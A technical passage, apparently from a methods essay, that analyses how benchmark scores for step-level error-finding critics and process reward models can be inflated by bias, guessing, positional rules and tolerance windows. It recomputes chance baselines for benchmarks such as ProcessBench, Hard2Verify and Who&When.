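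The mixture favours under-flagging when most steps are correct. PRMBench's solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so a critic that accepts almost everything gets a high F1 on correct steps. One process reward model, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, accepted 95.0% of correct steps but caught only 13.0% of wrong ones, and its PRM-Score was 54.2. A Skywork model with the opposite bias accepted 30.1% of correct steps, caught 79.7% of wrong ones and scored 36.2. The harmonic mean of the two step accuracies would reverse their ranking, giving the RLHFlow model about 23 and the Skywork model about 44.

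A good score over all steps also does not guarantee skill at finding the first error. Xu and colleagues report scores for the two tasks separately on MPBench. Of the 12 models they tested, InternVL2.5-38B, an open model that reads text and images, scored highest at finding the first error (55.3) but lowest at judging every step (28.2). GPT-4o did well on both, scoring 51.2 on the first error and 74.4 on every step.

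### Formulas and the bias each tolerates

The last column gives the bias that each formula penalizes least. For the two kinds of F1 that depend on the mix, it also gives the condition for this.

| Score | Formula | Bias it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 2 × A_err × A_cor / (A_err + A_cor) | Neither extreme, since it is low if either accuracy is low |
| Balanced accuracy | (A_err + A_cor) / 2 | Under-flagging |
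| MR-Score | w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × A_err + w₃ × explanation accuracy | Over-flagging, because most of the weight is on flawed solutions |
| Exact-step F1, as AgentForesight defines it | 2 × A_err / (1 + detection rate) | Over-flagging, because false alarms cost nothing |
| Exact-step F1, counting all alarms | 2 × exact hits / (flawed solutions + all flags) | Over-flagging, if most solutions are flawed |
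| PRM-Score and RM-Score (MPBench's name for it) | w₁ × F1(wrong steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps) | Under-flagging, if most steps are correct |

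## What critics score without reading the solution

The over-flagging and under-flagging critics compared so far are biased, but they do read the solutions. A program that never reads them can also earn marks by always giving the same answer or by guessing. How many marks it can earn depends on the scoring method, and a published result is hard to interpret without that baseline.

### Constant answers

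Consider a constructed critic that flags each solution with probability p, whatever the solution contains. When it flags a flawed solution, it names the first-error step with probability h. Its detection rate and its false alarm rate are both p, so on average

A_err = p × h

A_cor = 1 − p

The table gives this critic's expected scores at the two extremes, with h = 0.2 and e = 0.60, the invented set's share of flawed solutions. The MR-Scores use the weights that reproduce Zeng and colleagues' results and include no marks for explanations, because this critic gives none.

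| Score | Flags nothing (p = 0) | Flags everything (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 1 − e = 0.40 | e × h = 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | h/2 = 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| MR-Score | 0 | 0.3 × h = 0.06 |

Pooled and balanced accuracy are both linear in p, so a critic that mixes flags and passes at random can't beat the better of flagging everything and flagging nothing. On balanced accuracy, flagging nothing scores higher unless h is 1. On pooled accuracy, flagging everything scores higher if h is greater than (1 − e)/e. That threshold is 0.32 on ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset, but only 0.02 on the logical deduction traces in BIG-Bench Mistake, where almost every trace contains a mistake.

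A critic that guesses without reading the solution earns little on MR-Score. If h were 0.2 on Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, flagging everything would earn 6 out of 100. Even so, four of the 14 critics they tested without worked examples scored below that. The highest of the four was MAmmoTH-70B, a model specialized in mathematics, at 5.0. Two of the others, WizardMath and MetaMath, had trouble following the instructions.

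### The best guess under the harmonic mean

Both constant critics score zero on the harmonic mean, but a critic that flags some solutions at random and passes the rest does not. Its best flagging rate follows from the reciprocal of the score:

1/H = ½ × [1/(p × h) + 1/(1 − p)]

H is largest where the sum in brackets is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 1/(h × p²) = 1/(1 − p)², so 1 − p = p√h and

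p = 1/(1 + √h)

Substituting this into the formula for H gives the guesser's highest score:

H = 2h/(1 + √h)²

With h = 0.2, the guesser scores highest by flagging 69% of solutions. It then names the right step in 13.8% of flawed solutions and passes 30.9% of correct ones, for a score of 19.1 out of 100. The best rate is above half because a flag on a flawed solution names the right step only one time in five, which makes A_err the lower of the two accuracies. Flagging half of the solutions at random would score 16.7.

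The baseline rises with h. The best guess scores 11.5 if h is 0.1, 34.3 if h is 0.5, and 50 if h is 1. These scores are calculated from the expected accuracies. A guesser's average score over many small test sets would be slightly lower because the harmonic mean is concave.

### ProcessBench entries beside a guesser

The value of h depends on where the annotators' labels fall. A rule that doesn't read the solution can beat picking a step at random only if first errors are more common at some steps than others, as they are on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues found that many fall in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 on the two Olympiad-level subsets.

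Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how often the best fixed-step guess is right in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They chose the step using a random half of the flawed solutions, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits. If a solution was too short to contain the chosen step, they used its last step instead. Putting their figures into the formula gives a guesser's score for each subset. The table shows these scores alongside those of the 25 critics in Zheng and colleagues' main results.

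| Subset | Best fixed step | How often it is right (h) | Guesser's harmonic mean | Published critics below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 27.6% | 23.7 | 4 of 25 |
| MATH | 1 | 24.0% | 21.6 | 4 of 25 |
| OlympiadBench | 2 | 22.1% | 20.5 | 8 of 25 |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 23.8% | 21.5 | 10 of 25 |

The guesser averages 21.8 over the four subsets, and five of the 25 critics average less. All five are general, mathematics or coding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Later papers report similarly low scores. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains a judge to reason about each step before ruling on it, reports 14.2 on OlympiadBench and 18.0 on Omni-MATH for a baseline model fine-tuned to classify steps directly.

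A guesser could do slightly better by using solution length. On Omni-MATH, 92.5% of flawed solutions have at least five steps, compared with 81.7% of correct ones. If the first error were at step 1 as often in these longer flawed solutions as in flawed solutions overall, limiting its flags to solutions with at least five steps would raise the guesser's score from 21.5 to about 23.

A critic that scores below the guesser can still have learned something, because the guesser's flagging rate is tuned to the harmonic mean and a biased critic's is not. A more informative comparison gives the guesser the same false alarm rate as the critic, so that the guesser locates a fraction h × (1 − A_cor) of the errors. All six critics in the next table score below 21.5 on Omni-MATH.

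| Critic | Harmonic mean | False alarm rate (%) | A_err (%) | A_err of a guesser with the same false alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 21.0 | 58.1 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B | 20.0 | 8.3 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 15.8 | 54.8 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12.1 | 91.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 99.2 | 32.0 | 23.6 |

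Meta-Llama-3-70B located 85 of the 759 errors, while a guesser that flagged equally rarely would have located about 15. The model clearly has some skill, and its score is low because it flags too rarely. Llama-3.1-8B flags almost everything and has the lowest harmonic mean in the table, but it names the right step more often than always guessing the best fixed step would.

Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2-7B are close enough to the guesser that chance could explain the difference. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B is noticeably worse than the guesser. If it flags flawed solutions at least as often as correct ones, its hit rate is at most 17.5%, and always naming step 1 would have been right more often. It could still be detecting errors but marking the wrong step.

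The same check would help with *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which calls the ProcessBench score of a model trained on automatically generated labels very low and attributes this to the labels. A low harmonic mean can come from a model that can't locate errors or from one with a strong bias, and comparing the model's two accuracies with a guesser's would help tell which.

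### Hard2Verify's baseline of 50

*Hard2Verify* treats 50 as the score of random guessing. A footnote defines a random guesser as a critic that is right on half of the correct samples and half of the incorrect ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy and a harmonic mean of 50. The paper uses the same baseline for finding the first error, and concludes that even the best process reward models perform significantly below random guessing.

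That baseline is right for yes/no verdicts, whether on single steps or whole solutions, because a coin flip accepts half of the correct ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. The first wrong step is harder to guess. A coin flip still passes half of the correct solutions, but on a flawed solution the critic has to flag it and also pick the right step, so A_err is h/2. By the formula above, a guesser scores 50 only when h is 1.

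Hard2Verify's solutions average 9.3 steps, so a critic that picks a step at random has an h of about 0.11. If it also flagged solutions by coin flip, it would score about 10 on the harmonic mean and 28 on balanced accuracy. The best flagging rate would raise the harmonic mean to about 12. Errors in these solutions tend to appear after a few steps, so always picking the same well-chosen step might be right more often. If that step were right one time in five, the harmonic mean at the best flagging rate would be 19.

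This changes the conclusion about Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the paper's example. The model is weak on this benchmark, but it is not worse than chance. Its harmonic mean of 37.3 is two to three times what a guesser could get. It located 28% of first errors, while a guesser with the same false alarm rate would have located about 9% even with h = 0.2.

Some critics do score at that level. The two Skywork process reward models score 8.4 and 7.5. Qwen2.5-7B scores 16.0, which is above a guesser that picks steps at random but below one with an h of 0.2. The paper also says that Seed-OSS-36B is the only smaller open model that beats random guessing. But by the paper's own baseline, a harmonic mean of 50, the only one that does is Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 50.5, while Seed-OSS-36B scores 45.2.

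A critic that flags nothing scores exactly 50 on balanced accuracy, so 50 is a legitimate baseline. A critic such as gpt-oss-20B can score below 50 and still have some skill at locating errors.

### Positional rules and lift

Naagarajan and Streif propose a general way to discount guesses about position. Their audit, from October 2026, covers 14 splits of five benchmarks, including the four ProcessBench subsets. For each split they score three rules that see only the number of steps: always name the first step, always name the middle one, and always name the last. They then define the lift of a method as

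lift = accuracy at naming the labelled step − accuracy of the best positional rule

They select the rule on a random half of each split and score it on the other half, so that the runs used to choose the rule aren't also used to test it. They also test whether each method's lift could be due to chance, and correct for the number of comparisons.

The rules did best on SILENT-Bench, a set of failed runs by agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. Always naming the last step gave the right answer on 67% to 96% of runs in three of the benchmark's five splits.

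| Split | Random step (%) | Always the last step (%) | Method based on the agent's activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 67 | 31 |
| Airline, Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 88 | 53 |
| Retail, Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 96 | 12 |

These figures mostly reflect the labelling rule. The label is supposed to mark the step that made failure unavoidable, but in most failed runs the agent gave up while success was still possible. Such runs have no decisive step, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). On a smaller group of 38 runs with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, and a step picked at random was right 43% of the time. Short runs also raise every rule's score. In the Llama-3.1-8B airline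 split, 14 of the 34 failed runs have only one step, so every rule gets them right.

A capable critic can score badly on such labels because it looks for something else. GPT-4o, used as a judge, tended to name an early cause of the failure. Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, matched 41% of the labels in the Llama-3.1-8B airline split. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the point of giving up as the decisive step, it matched 85%, still slightly below the last-step rule. A method with negative lift has therefore not shown skill beyond position, but it may still have used the content.

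The best position to guess varies between datasets. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI agents doing scientific work, 68.1% of the 116 runs with an error first go wrong at step 0. Always guessing step 0 would therefore be right 68.1% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random step and 0% for the last step. The paper attributes part of this concentration at step 0 to the software around the agents, which usually makes their first substantive action a tool call. On a test set that also included error-free runs, a guesser with an h of 0.681 that flagged 55% of runs could reach a harmonic mean of about 41.

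The typical position of the first error can also differ within one benchmark. Fan and colleagues found that first errors in AgentProcessBench come late in the customer-service conversations of τ²-Bench but often at step 1 in the question-answering sets HotpotQA and GAIA. Guessing a different step for each subset could score higher than guessing the same step for all of them, so a single positional baseline for the whole benchmark would be too low.

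### The audit's results on ProcessBench

Positional rules do little better than picking a random step on ProcessBench. The best of the three is right on 16% to 23% of flawed solutions, depending on the subset, while a random pick is right on 14% to 21%. Naagarajan and Streif used the benchmark to check that lift reflects real skill. They sampled 200 flawed solutions from each subset and asked two language models for the index of the first wrong step.

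| Subset | Best positional rule (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Lift | Mistral-Small-24B (%) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.3 | 52.0 | +32.7 | 48.5 | +29.2 |
| MATH | 18.9 | 38.0 | +19.1 | 33.0 | +14.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 18.4 | 32.0 | +13.6 | 27.5 | +9.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 22.5 | 33.0 | +10.5 | 32.0 | +9.5 |

Across the audit, Naagarajan and Streif compared 30 pairs of a method and a baseline. In six pairs, the method's gain over the baseline remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All six were on ProcessBench, with Qwen2.5-7B on every subset and Mistral-Small-24B on GSM8K and MATH. A simple text heuristic, which looks for error markers, repetition and drift from the task, gained 2.7 points on GSM8K and lost up to 5.0 on the other subsets.

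Despite this result, it may still be possible to locate agent failures. Six of ten published results on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, also beat their positional baseline. Naagarajan and Streif could not rerun the systems, so they assessed these results separately, using the reported accuracies.

A method's lift depends on which rules the baseline includes. First errors on ProcessBench cluster near the beginning but not at step 0, so the rules that always name the first, middle or last step all miss the peak. Always naming the best fixed step is right up to nine points more often than the best of those three rules. Measured against that stronger baseline, Mistral-Small-24B's lift on OlympiadBench would fall from 9.1 to about 5 points. On the automatically generated runs in Who&When, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for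 the best of the three rules and 25.4% for the best result in the benchmark's own paper. Naagarajan and Streif kept the three rules as their main baseline and did not repeat the significance tests with the larger set.

Lift also ignores false alarms. The audit's ProcessBench figures come only from flawed solutions, so a critic isn't penalized for flagging every solution. Qwen2.5-7B has a lift of 32.7 points on GSM8K, but Zheng and colleagues found that, with a vote over eight answers, it raised false alarms on two-thirds of the correct solutions in that subset. Lift corrects A_err for error positions guessed by luck, but A_cor is still needed to account for false alarms.

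### Rescaling so that guesses score zero

Subtracting a baseline and dividing by the room left above it puts guesses at zero and perfect answers at 100. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, do this for programs that AI agents write to check whether a task was done properly. Each program passes or fails a set of valid and invalid solutions. If TPR is the percentage of valid solutions it passes and TNR the percentage of invalid ones it fails, the rescaled balanced accuracy is

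TPR + TNR − 100

A program that always passes, always fails or answers at random gets a rescaled score of zero on average. The rescaling is linear, so it does not change any ranking, but it makes weak results easier to recognize. The programs written by Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, the weakest of the 19 models in the main comparison, passed 21.1% of valid solutions and failed 89.5% of invalid ones. Their plain balanced accuracy of 55.3 might look like moderate skill, but their rescaled score is only 10.6. Many generated programs fail every solution and so score zero. Scores can also fall below zero, because a program that crashes or gives no valid verdict gets no credit on either kind of solution.

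The same formula does not work for naming steps. With A_cor and A_err in place of the two rates, a critic that flags nothing still scores zero, but one that flags everything scores 100 × (h − 1), or −80 if h is 0.2. To give every flagging rate the same expected score, the formula has to charge each false alarm only what a random flag would earn on a flawed solution:

A_err − h × (1 − A_cor)

For the constructed critic this score is p × h − h × p = 0, whatever p is, and for a perfect critic it is 1. Guessing therefore gains nothing, but the formula still favours over-flagging, which is a serious drawback. With h = 0.2, five points of A_cor count for only one point of A_err, so a critic with some skill at locating errors loses little by raising a great many false alarms.

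Dividing lift by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score also produces extreme values when guessing by position alone is almost always right. On the retail runs, the last-step rule is less than four points short of a perfect score, so a method 85 points below it gets a normalized score of about −23, where a perfect method scores 1. Naagarajan and Streif therefore report plain lift as their main figure. They also give a version of the normalized score that never divides by less than 0.10, which raises that result to −8.5.

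It is safer to correct the scores for noticing an error and for locating it separately for guessing. The detection rate plus A_cor, minus 100, is zero for any critic that guesses, and h is the baseline for the hit rate. The table applies both corrections to four process reward models on Hard2Verify.

| Process reward model | Detection rate + A_cor − 100 | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.6 | 35.9 |
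| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 11.8 | 40.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 9.5 | 29.9 |

Only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is clearly better than a guesser at noticing that a solution is flawed. The other three models could have no advantage over a guesser, because each A_cor is based on just 17 or 18 correct solutions. Three of the four models name the right step far more often than the 11% expected from a random pick. Skywork-PRM-7B flagged 70 flawed solutions and named the right step in four, about half as many as random picks would have found.

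## Giving credit for near misses

Exact match doesn't measure how far Skywork-PRM-7B's 66 misplaced flags were from the label. A flag one step away scores the same as one ten steps away. That is harsh if the label could reasonably have gone one step earlier or later, and annotators often disagree about where it belongs.

### How often annotators agree

ProcessBench's first three annotators agreed far more often on correct solutions than on flawed ones.

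| Subset | Correct solutions: first three agreed (%) | Flawed solutions: first three agreed (%) | Flawed solutions: five annotators needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9 | 66.7 | 12.1 |
| MATH | 91.9 | 59.4 | 16.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0 | 52.8 | 23.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1 | 47.8 | 26.6 |

These figures overstate how often the annotators agreed, because they cover only the solutions that stayed in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all for lack of agreement. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, counting both flawed and correct ones, so they probably agreed on less than half of everything they read, even with the reference solutions in front of them.

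Some of the disagreement on flawed solutions must have been about whether they contained an error at all, and some about where the error was. The published figures do not separate the two, and credit for near misses can help only with the second.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how one annotator would score as a critic. Whether a solution needed four annotators or five, three of them matched the final label. On Omni-MATH, the average annotator therefore matched the label on about 83% of flawed solutions and 94% of correct ones, for a harmonic mean of about 88. This estimate is generous because each annotator's own answer helped decide the label. For comparison, o1-mini scored 82.4 on the same subset.

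Wrong labels also limit what a perfect critic can score. If a share ε of flawed solutions has the label on the wrong step, a critic that always finds the true first error gets

A_err = 1 − ε

With ε = 0.10, a perfect critic's A_err is 0.90, and its harmonic mean is at most 0.95 even if it passes every correct solution. If the annotators also overlooked an error in 5% of the solutions they called correct, the perfect critic would flag those solutions and its harmonic mean would fall to 0.92. A critic that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can therefore score higher than a perfect one. Accepting answers one step from the label would restore the perfect critic's credit only where the wrong label is one step off.

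Annotators find it no easier to agree on runs by AI agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, for which three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed. Each run therefore has one label, and labels settled by discussion count as much as those nobody questioned.

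### Where one step ends and the next begins

The label also depends on how someone split the text into steps. In Ana's shopping sum, the first error is at step 1, where the pens come to 15 dollars. If the notebook and pen costs shared a step, the label would be 0. If each cost took two steps, one for the quantities and one for the product, the label would be 3. With that two-step split, a critic that pointed to step 2, where the pen calculation begins, would miss by one even though it had found the same mistake.

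ProcessBench redoes the paragraph breaks, which makes the steps more uniform but doesn't make any particular boundary the right one. Splitting a solution into more steps also makes exact match harder, because the critic has more steps to choose from and more steps near the error belong to the same thought.

Disagreement about step boundaries or numbering can greatly lower an exact-match score. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) asked eight language models to find the critical step in short AI-agent runs that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled. The models named the labelled step in only 9% to 15% of cases, but came within one step of it in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect a difference in convention. In their data, an agent's action and the response it gets form one step, steps are numbered from 0, and the label is on the agent's decision. A model that counts from 1,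 or points to the response in which the error becomes visible, could be off by one almost every time.

That reading is plausible, because eight different models are unlikely to have missed by the same small distance through lack of skill. Short runs make it easy to come within one step, but also to hit the exact step by luck. In a five-step run, a random pick would be exactly right 20% of the time, more often than any of the eight models. Something seems to have shifted their answers away from the labeled step. The error could equally be in the labels, which no person checked, since the prompt that listed the error categories already told the models to count from 0.

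An evaluator can test for a numbering problem by adding one to every prediction, or subtracting one, and scoring the critic again. If exact accuracy jumps, the numbering is off and the evaluator can correct it. Accepting every answer within one step would hide the problem and count the critic's real mistakes as correct.

### Tolerance windows

A tolerance window accepts any step close enough to the label. With a tolerance of k steps, a critic's answer p on a flawed solution with label t counts as right if the critic flagged the solution and

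|p − t| ≤ k

Exact match is the case k = 0. Who&When uses this measure on its 58 hand-crafted runs, which come from one five-agent system and are 5 to 130 steps long. GPT-4o judged each run in three ways: reading the whole run at once, reading step by step and stopping at the first mistake it saw, and repeatedly choosing the half of the run that contained the mistake.

The table shows the published results, averaged over trials with and without the correct answer to the task. The last column is the most that a random pick could score, as explained below.

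| Tolerance | All at once (%) | Step by step (%) | Binary search (%) | Upper limit for a random pick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.39 | 7.90 | 6.90 | 4.2 |
| ±1 | 12.07 | 14.66 | 13.79 | 12.5 |
| ±2 | 19.83 | 16.38 | 18.97 | 20.8 |
| ±3 | 30.17 | 18.10 | 22.41 | 29.1 |
| ±4 | 37.07 | 31.90 | 31.89 | 37.4 |
| ±5 | 43.10 | 33.62 | 36.21 | 45.8 |

At a tolerance of ±1, judging step by step has a small lead over judging all at once, with 17 correct judgements against 14 (58 runs, judged twice each). Judging all at once leads from ±2 onward, and at ±5 it is ahead by 50 to 39. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods given more context become competitive once the score allows some tolerance.

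### What chance scores inside a window

A wider window also helps a critic that picks steps at random. In a solution of n steps, the window contains at most 2k + 1 steps, so a random pick lands inside it with probability

chance ≤ (2k + 1)/n

The chance that a random pick lands within k steps of the error is at most 2k + 1 times the chance of an exact hit. On the hand-crafted runs, a random pick is exactly right 4.16% of the time, so it could land within 5 steps up to 11 × 4.16% ≈ 46% of the time.

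The true figure is lower because windows get cut off at the ends of a run. If the first error is at step 0, a ±5 window contains six steps instead of 11. When every position is equally likely to hold the label, and n is greater than k, the average is

chance = [(2k + 1)n − k(k + 1)]/n²

For a run of 24 steps, this gives 41% at ±5 instead of 46%. The drop is largest for the shortest runs.

The all-at-once results stay within three points of the upper limit on chance at every tolerance. Random picks could therefore produce about the same rise, from 4% to 43%, so it may reflect no skill at getting close to the error. The method could still have some skill, because the true chance level is below the limit. Scoring random picks on the same 58 runs would settle this, but the published table has no random baseline for the wider windows.

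*DIAGNOSING WITH INSIGHTS* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and a newer model, GPT-5.1. The table shows its results on the hand-crafted runs when the judge was not given the correct answer to the task.

| Judge and method | Exact (%) | ±1 (%) | ±3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 5.17 | 10.34 | 36.20 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 17.24 | 17.24 | 24.14 |
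| GPT-5.1, all at once | 3.45 | 12.07 | 29.31 |
| GPT-5.1, step by step | 24.14 | 32.76 | 44.83 |
| Upper limit for a random pick | 4.2 | 12.5 | 29.1 |

The all-at-once method again overtakes step-by-step judging as the window widens with GPT-4o, but step-by-step judging leads throughout with GPT-5.1, so the reversal is not a general property of the two methods. GPT-5.1 judging step by step also clearly beats chance, with a margin over the limit for chance of about 20 points for exact hits, 20 at ±1 and 16 at ±3. The wider windows raise its score by 21 points but don't increase that margin.

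Tolerance windows are least informative on short runs. Who&When leaves its other 126 runs, which have at most ten steps, out of its tolerance test because they would inflate the results. Bi and colleagues include them and report 78.57% at ±3 for GPT-5.1 when it judges the whole run at once. Published random baselines of 15% to 19% for exact hits suggest that these runs typically have five to seven steps. In a seven-step run, a random pick falls within three steps of the label about 76% of the time. Flawed solutions in ProcessBench are nearly as short, averaging 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.9 on OlympiadBench, so even a ±1 window gives credit to many random guesses.

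Anyone who uses a window also has to recalculate the positional baselines described earlier. With a tolerance of two steps, a critic that always names step 3 would get credit for every first error in steps 1 to 5, and many of the first errors in ProcessBench's two Olympiad-level subsets fall in that range.

### How tolerance shifts the balance

A tolerance window can raise A_err but not A_cor. On a flawed solution, flags that narrowly miss the first error also count as hits. On a correct solution, any flag is wrong, so there are no near misses to credit. As the window grows, A_err rises until every flag on a flawed solution counts and A_err equals the detection rate.

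Critics that flag often therefore have the most to gain, because they usually have more misplaced flags. Suppose one critic flags freely and another is cautious:

| | Free-flagging critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| A_cor (%) | 50 | 95 |
| A_err, exact (%) | 40 | 30 |
| A_err, ±1 (%) | 60 | 36 |
| Harmonic mean, exact | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Harmonic mean, ±1 | 54.5 | 52.2 |

The cautious critic leads under exact match, but the free-flagging critic leads at ±1, even though it raises a false alarm on half of all correct solutions. Part of its gain may be luck. If it flags 85% of flawed solutions, it flags the wrong step in 45% of all flawed solutions. In a ten-step solution with the error in the middle, two of the nine wrong steps are next to the right one, so placing the wrong flags at random among those nine would add about 10 of the 20 points it gains at ±1.

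The new ranking may be right. If the free-flagging critic detects more errors and often points just beside them, exact match undervalued it. But the evaluator has also changed, perhaps unintentionally, how much a false alarm lowers a critic's score relative to how much a useful flag raises it.

Giving credit for near misses also raises the scores of critics that guess without reading the solution. If a tolerance window makes a guesser's chosen step count as correct half the time instead of one time in five, the guesser's best possible harmonic mean rises from 19.1 to 34.3.

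Scoring code often makes this worse by subtracting one step number from the other, which treats −1 (no error) as the step before step 0. With a tolerance of one step, the code then marks a critic right if it misses an error at step 0 or flags step 0 of a correct solution.

With this mistake in the code, a program that always answered 0 on GSM8K would be marked right at ±1 on the roughly 28% of first errors at step 1, and on any at step 0. It would also be marked right on every correct solution, so its harmonic mean would be at least 43 when it should be zero. Checking for −1 before measuring any distance fixes this. Bi and colleagues use a plain difference, which is safe on a benchmark of failed runs as long as the program doesn't record "nothing found" as −1.

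### Average distance

A window gives an answer just outside it the same score as one far away. An alternative is to report the average distance from the label, |p − t|, as Zhang and colleagues do in *AgentForesight* for the failed runs in which the critic raised an alarm. Their critic averages 0.59 steps, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A missed error has no predicted step and so no distance, so a critic can improve its average distance by reporting no error on hard cases. On the agentic part of the test set, AgentDebug-7B has a lower average distance than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.00 against 1.31), even though its exact-step F1 is much worse (2.82 against 41.77). On the mathematics part, AgentDebug-7B detected no failures, so it has no average distance.

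The evaluator could give every missed error a fixed distance, such as the length of the run, but the choice of distance would determine much of the ranking. Average distance also depends on run length, because a guess can be further from the error in a 100-step run than in a ten-step one. A few very distant guesses can also outweigh many close ones. Evaluators should at least report the detection rate alongside any average distance.

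Zhang and colleagues use a smoother form of credit when they train their critic. Part of its reward for flagging a failed run is

r = exp(−(p − t)²/(2σ²))

where σ sets how quickly the credit fades. With σ = 1, an exact hit earns 1, a miss by one step earns 0.61 and a miss by two earns 0.14. This gives the model something to improve on before it can find the exact step. The full reward also subtracts a point if the critic passes a run that has already gone wrong or raises an alarm on a sound one, so the model can't collect partial credit by flagging everything. An evaluation score that uses the formula needs a similar penalty.

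### Ranked lists of suspects

Some critics score every step, so they can return several suspected steps. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) trains a small model to do this on Who&When's task. It reports how often the labelled step is among the top one, two or three, as well as the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the labelled step comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and 0 if it ranks lower.

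The process reward model gave Ana's steps 0 to 3 scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.60. Step 2 has the lowest score, so it is the top suspect, and step 1, the true first error, ranks second. The model is therefore wrong if only its top suspect counts and right if its top two count, and its reciprocal rank is 0.5. The threshold of 0.50 found the error because it picks the first step that scores below 0.50, while the ranking ignores the order of the steps.

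The table gives StepFinder's results beside GPT-4o's, with GPT-4o reading the whole run and listing three suspects.

| Runs | Method | Top one (%) | Top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, automatically generated | GPT-4o | 15.87 | 28.57 |
| Short, automatically generated | StepFinder | 28.84 | 60.31 |
| Hand-crafted | GPT-4o | 12.07 | 18.97 |
| Hand-crafted | StepFinder | 21.26 | 30.46 |

Allowing three different picks also triples the probability of including the labeled step by chance, to about 45% on the short runs and 14% on the hand-crafted ones. StepFinder beats both figures, but GPT-4o falls well below chance on the short runs.

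Choosing a model by its top-three accuracy can also mean fewer exact hits. On the hand-crafted runs, the version of StepFinder with the best top-one accuracy scores 22.99% on its first suspect and 29.89% on its first three. The version with the best top-three accuracy scores 16.67% and 35.06%.

A ranked list suits someone who is willing to check three steps. Those steps may be far apart, so this measure also gives credit when the critic's second or third choice is right and its first is far off. However, a ranking always includes a step, even for a correct solution, so the critic can't answer −1 to indicate that there is no error. The evaluator still needs a separate test of whether the critic accepts correct solutions.

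### Spans marked by annotators

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) lets annotators decide how much tolerance to allow in each case. Its benchmark contains 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. In each run, annotators marked the critical step and the shortest span around it whose decisions were "equally defensible" as the place where the run went wrong. If no neighbouring decision qualified, the span contained only the critical step. A strict score requires the exact step, and a loose score accepts any step in the span.

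With GPT-5.5 as the judge, two of the methods from Who&When change places:

| Method | Strict (%) | Loose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 39.02 | 51.33 |
| All at once | 38.29 | 51.89 |

The two methods are practically tied on both scores, with leads of only nine and seven runs out of 1,243. SearchAuditor, the method Liang and colleagues propose, leads clearly on both, at 44.89% and 58.73%.

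The spans average 4.3 messages in runs that average 73. They include replies from search tools, which a critic isn't allowed to name, so a typical span contains only two or three possible answers. A random guess would rarely land in one, except in the shortest runs. Span length also varies with the kind of mistake. When an agent gave an answer without evidence, the span averages only 1.7 messages because there is little doubt about where that happened, whereas a fixed window would still accept the neighbouring steps.

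The labels are the weak point because only one annotator labelled each run, after a language model had suggested where to look. Nobody has measured whether a second annotator would mark the same spans, and an annotator who marks generous ones makes the benchmark easier. Liang and colleagues also discarded runs in which several errors mattered equally, so the benchmark lacks the cases where a single label is hardest to assign.

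A benchmark with several annotators per solution could base credit on their answers. If three annotators chose step 4 and two chose step 5, a critic could earn full credit for step 4 and partial credit for step 5. The same rule would cover disagreement about whether the solution contains an error, which neither a window nor a span can do.

### Flags that come too late or too early

All these distances are the same for a flag two steps early and a flag two steps late, but a late flag can be worse for a person who starts at the flagged step and reads forward. If the flag is early, the reader checks some sound steps and then reaches the error. If it is late, the reader starts after the error and may never see it, though a careful reader might notice a suspicious number and trace it back.

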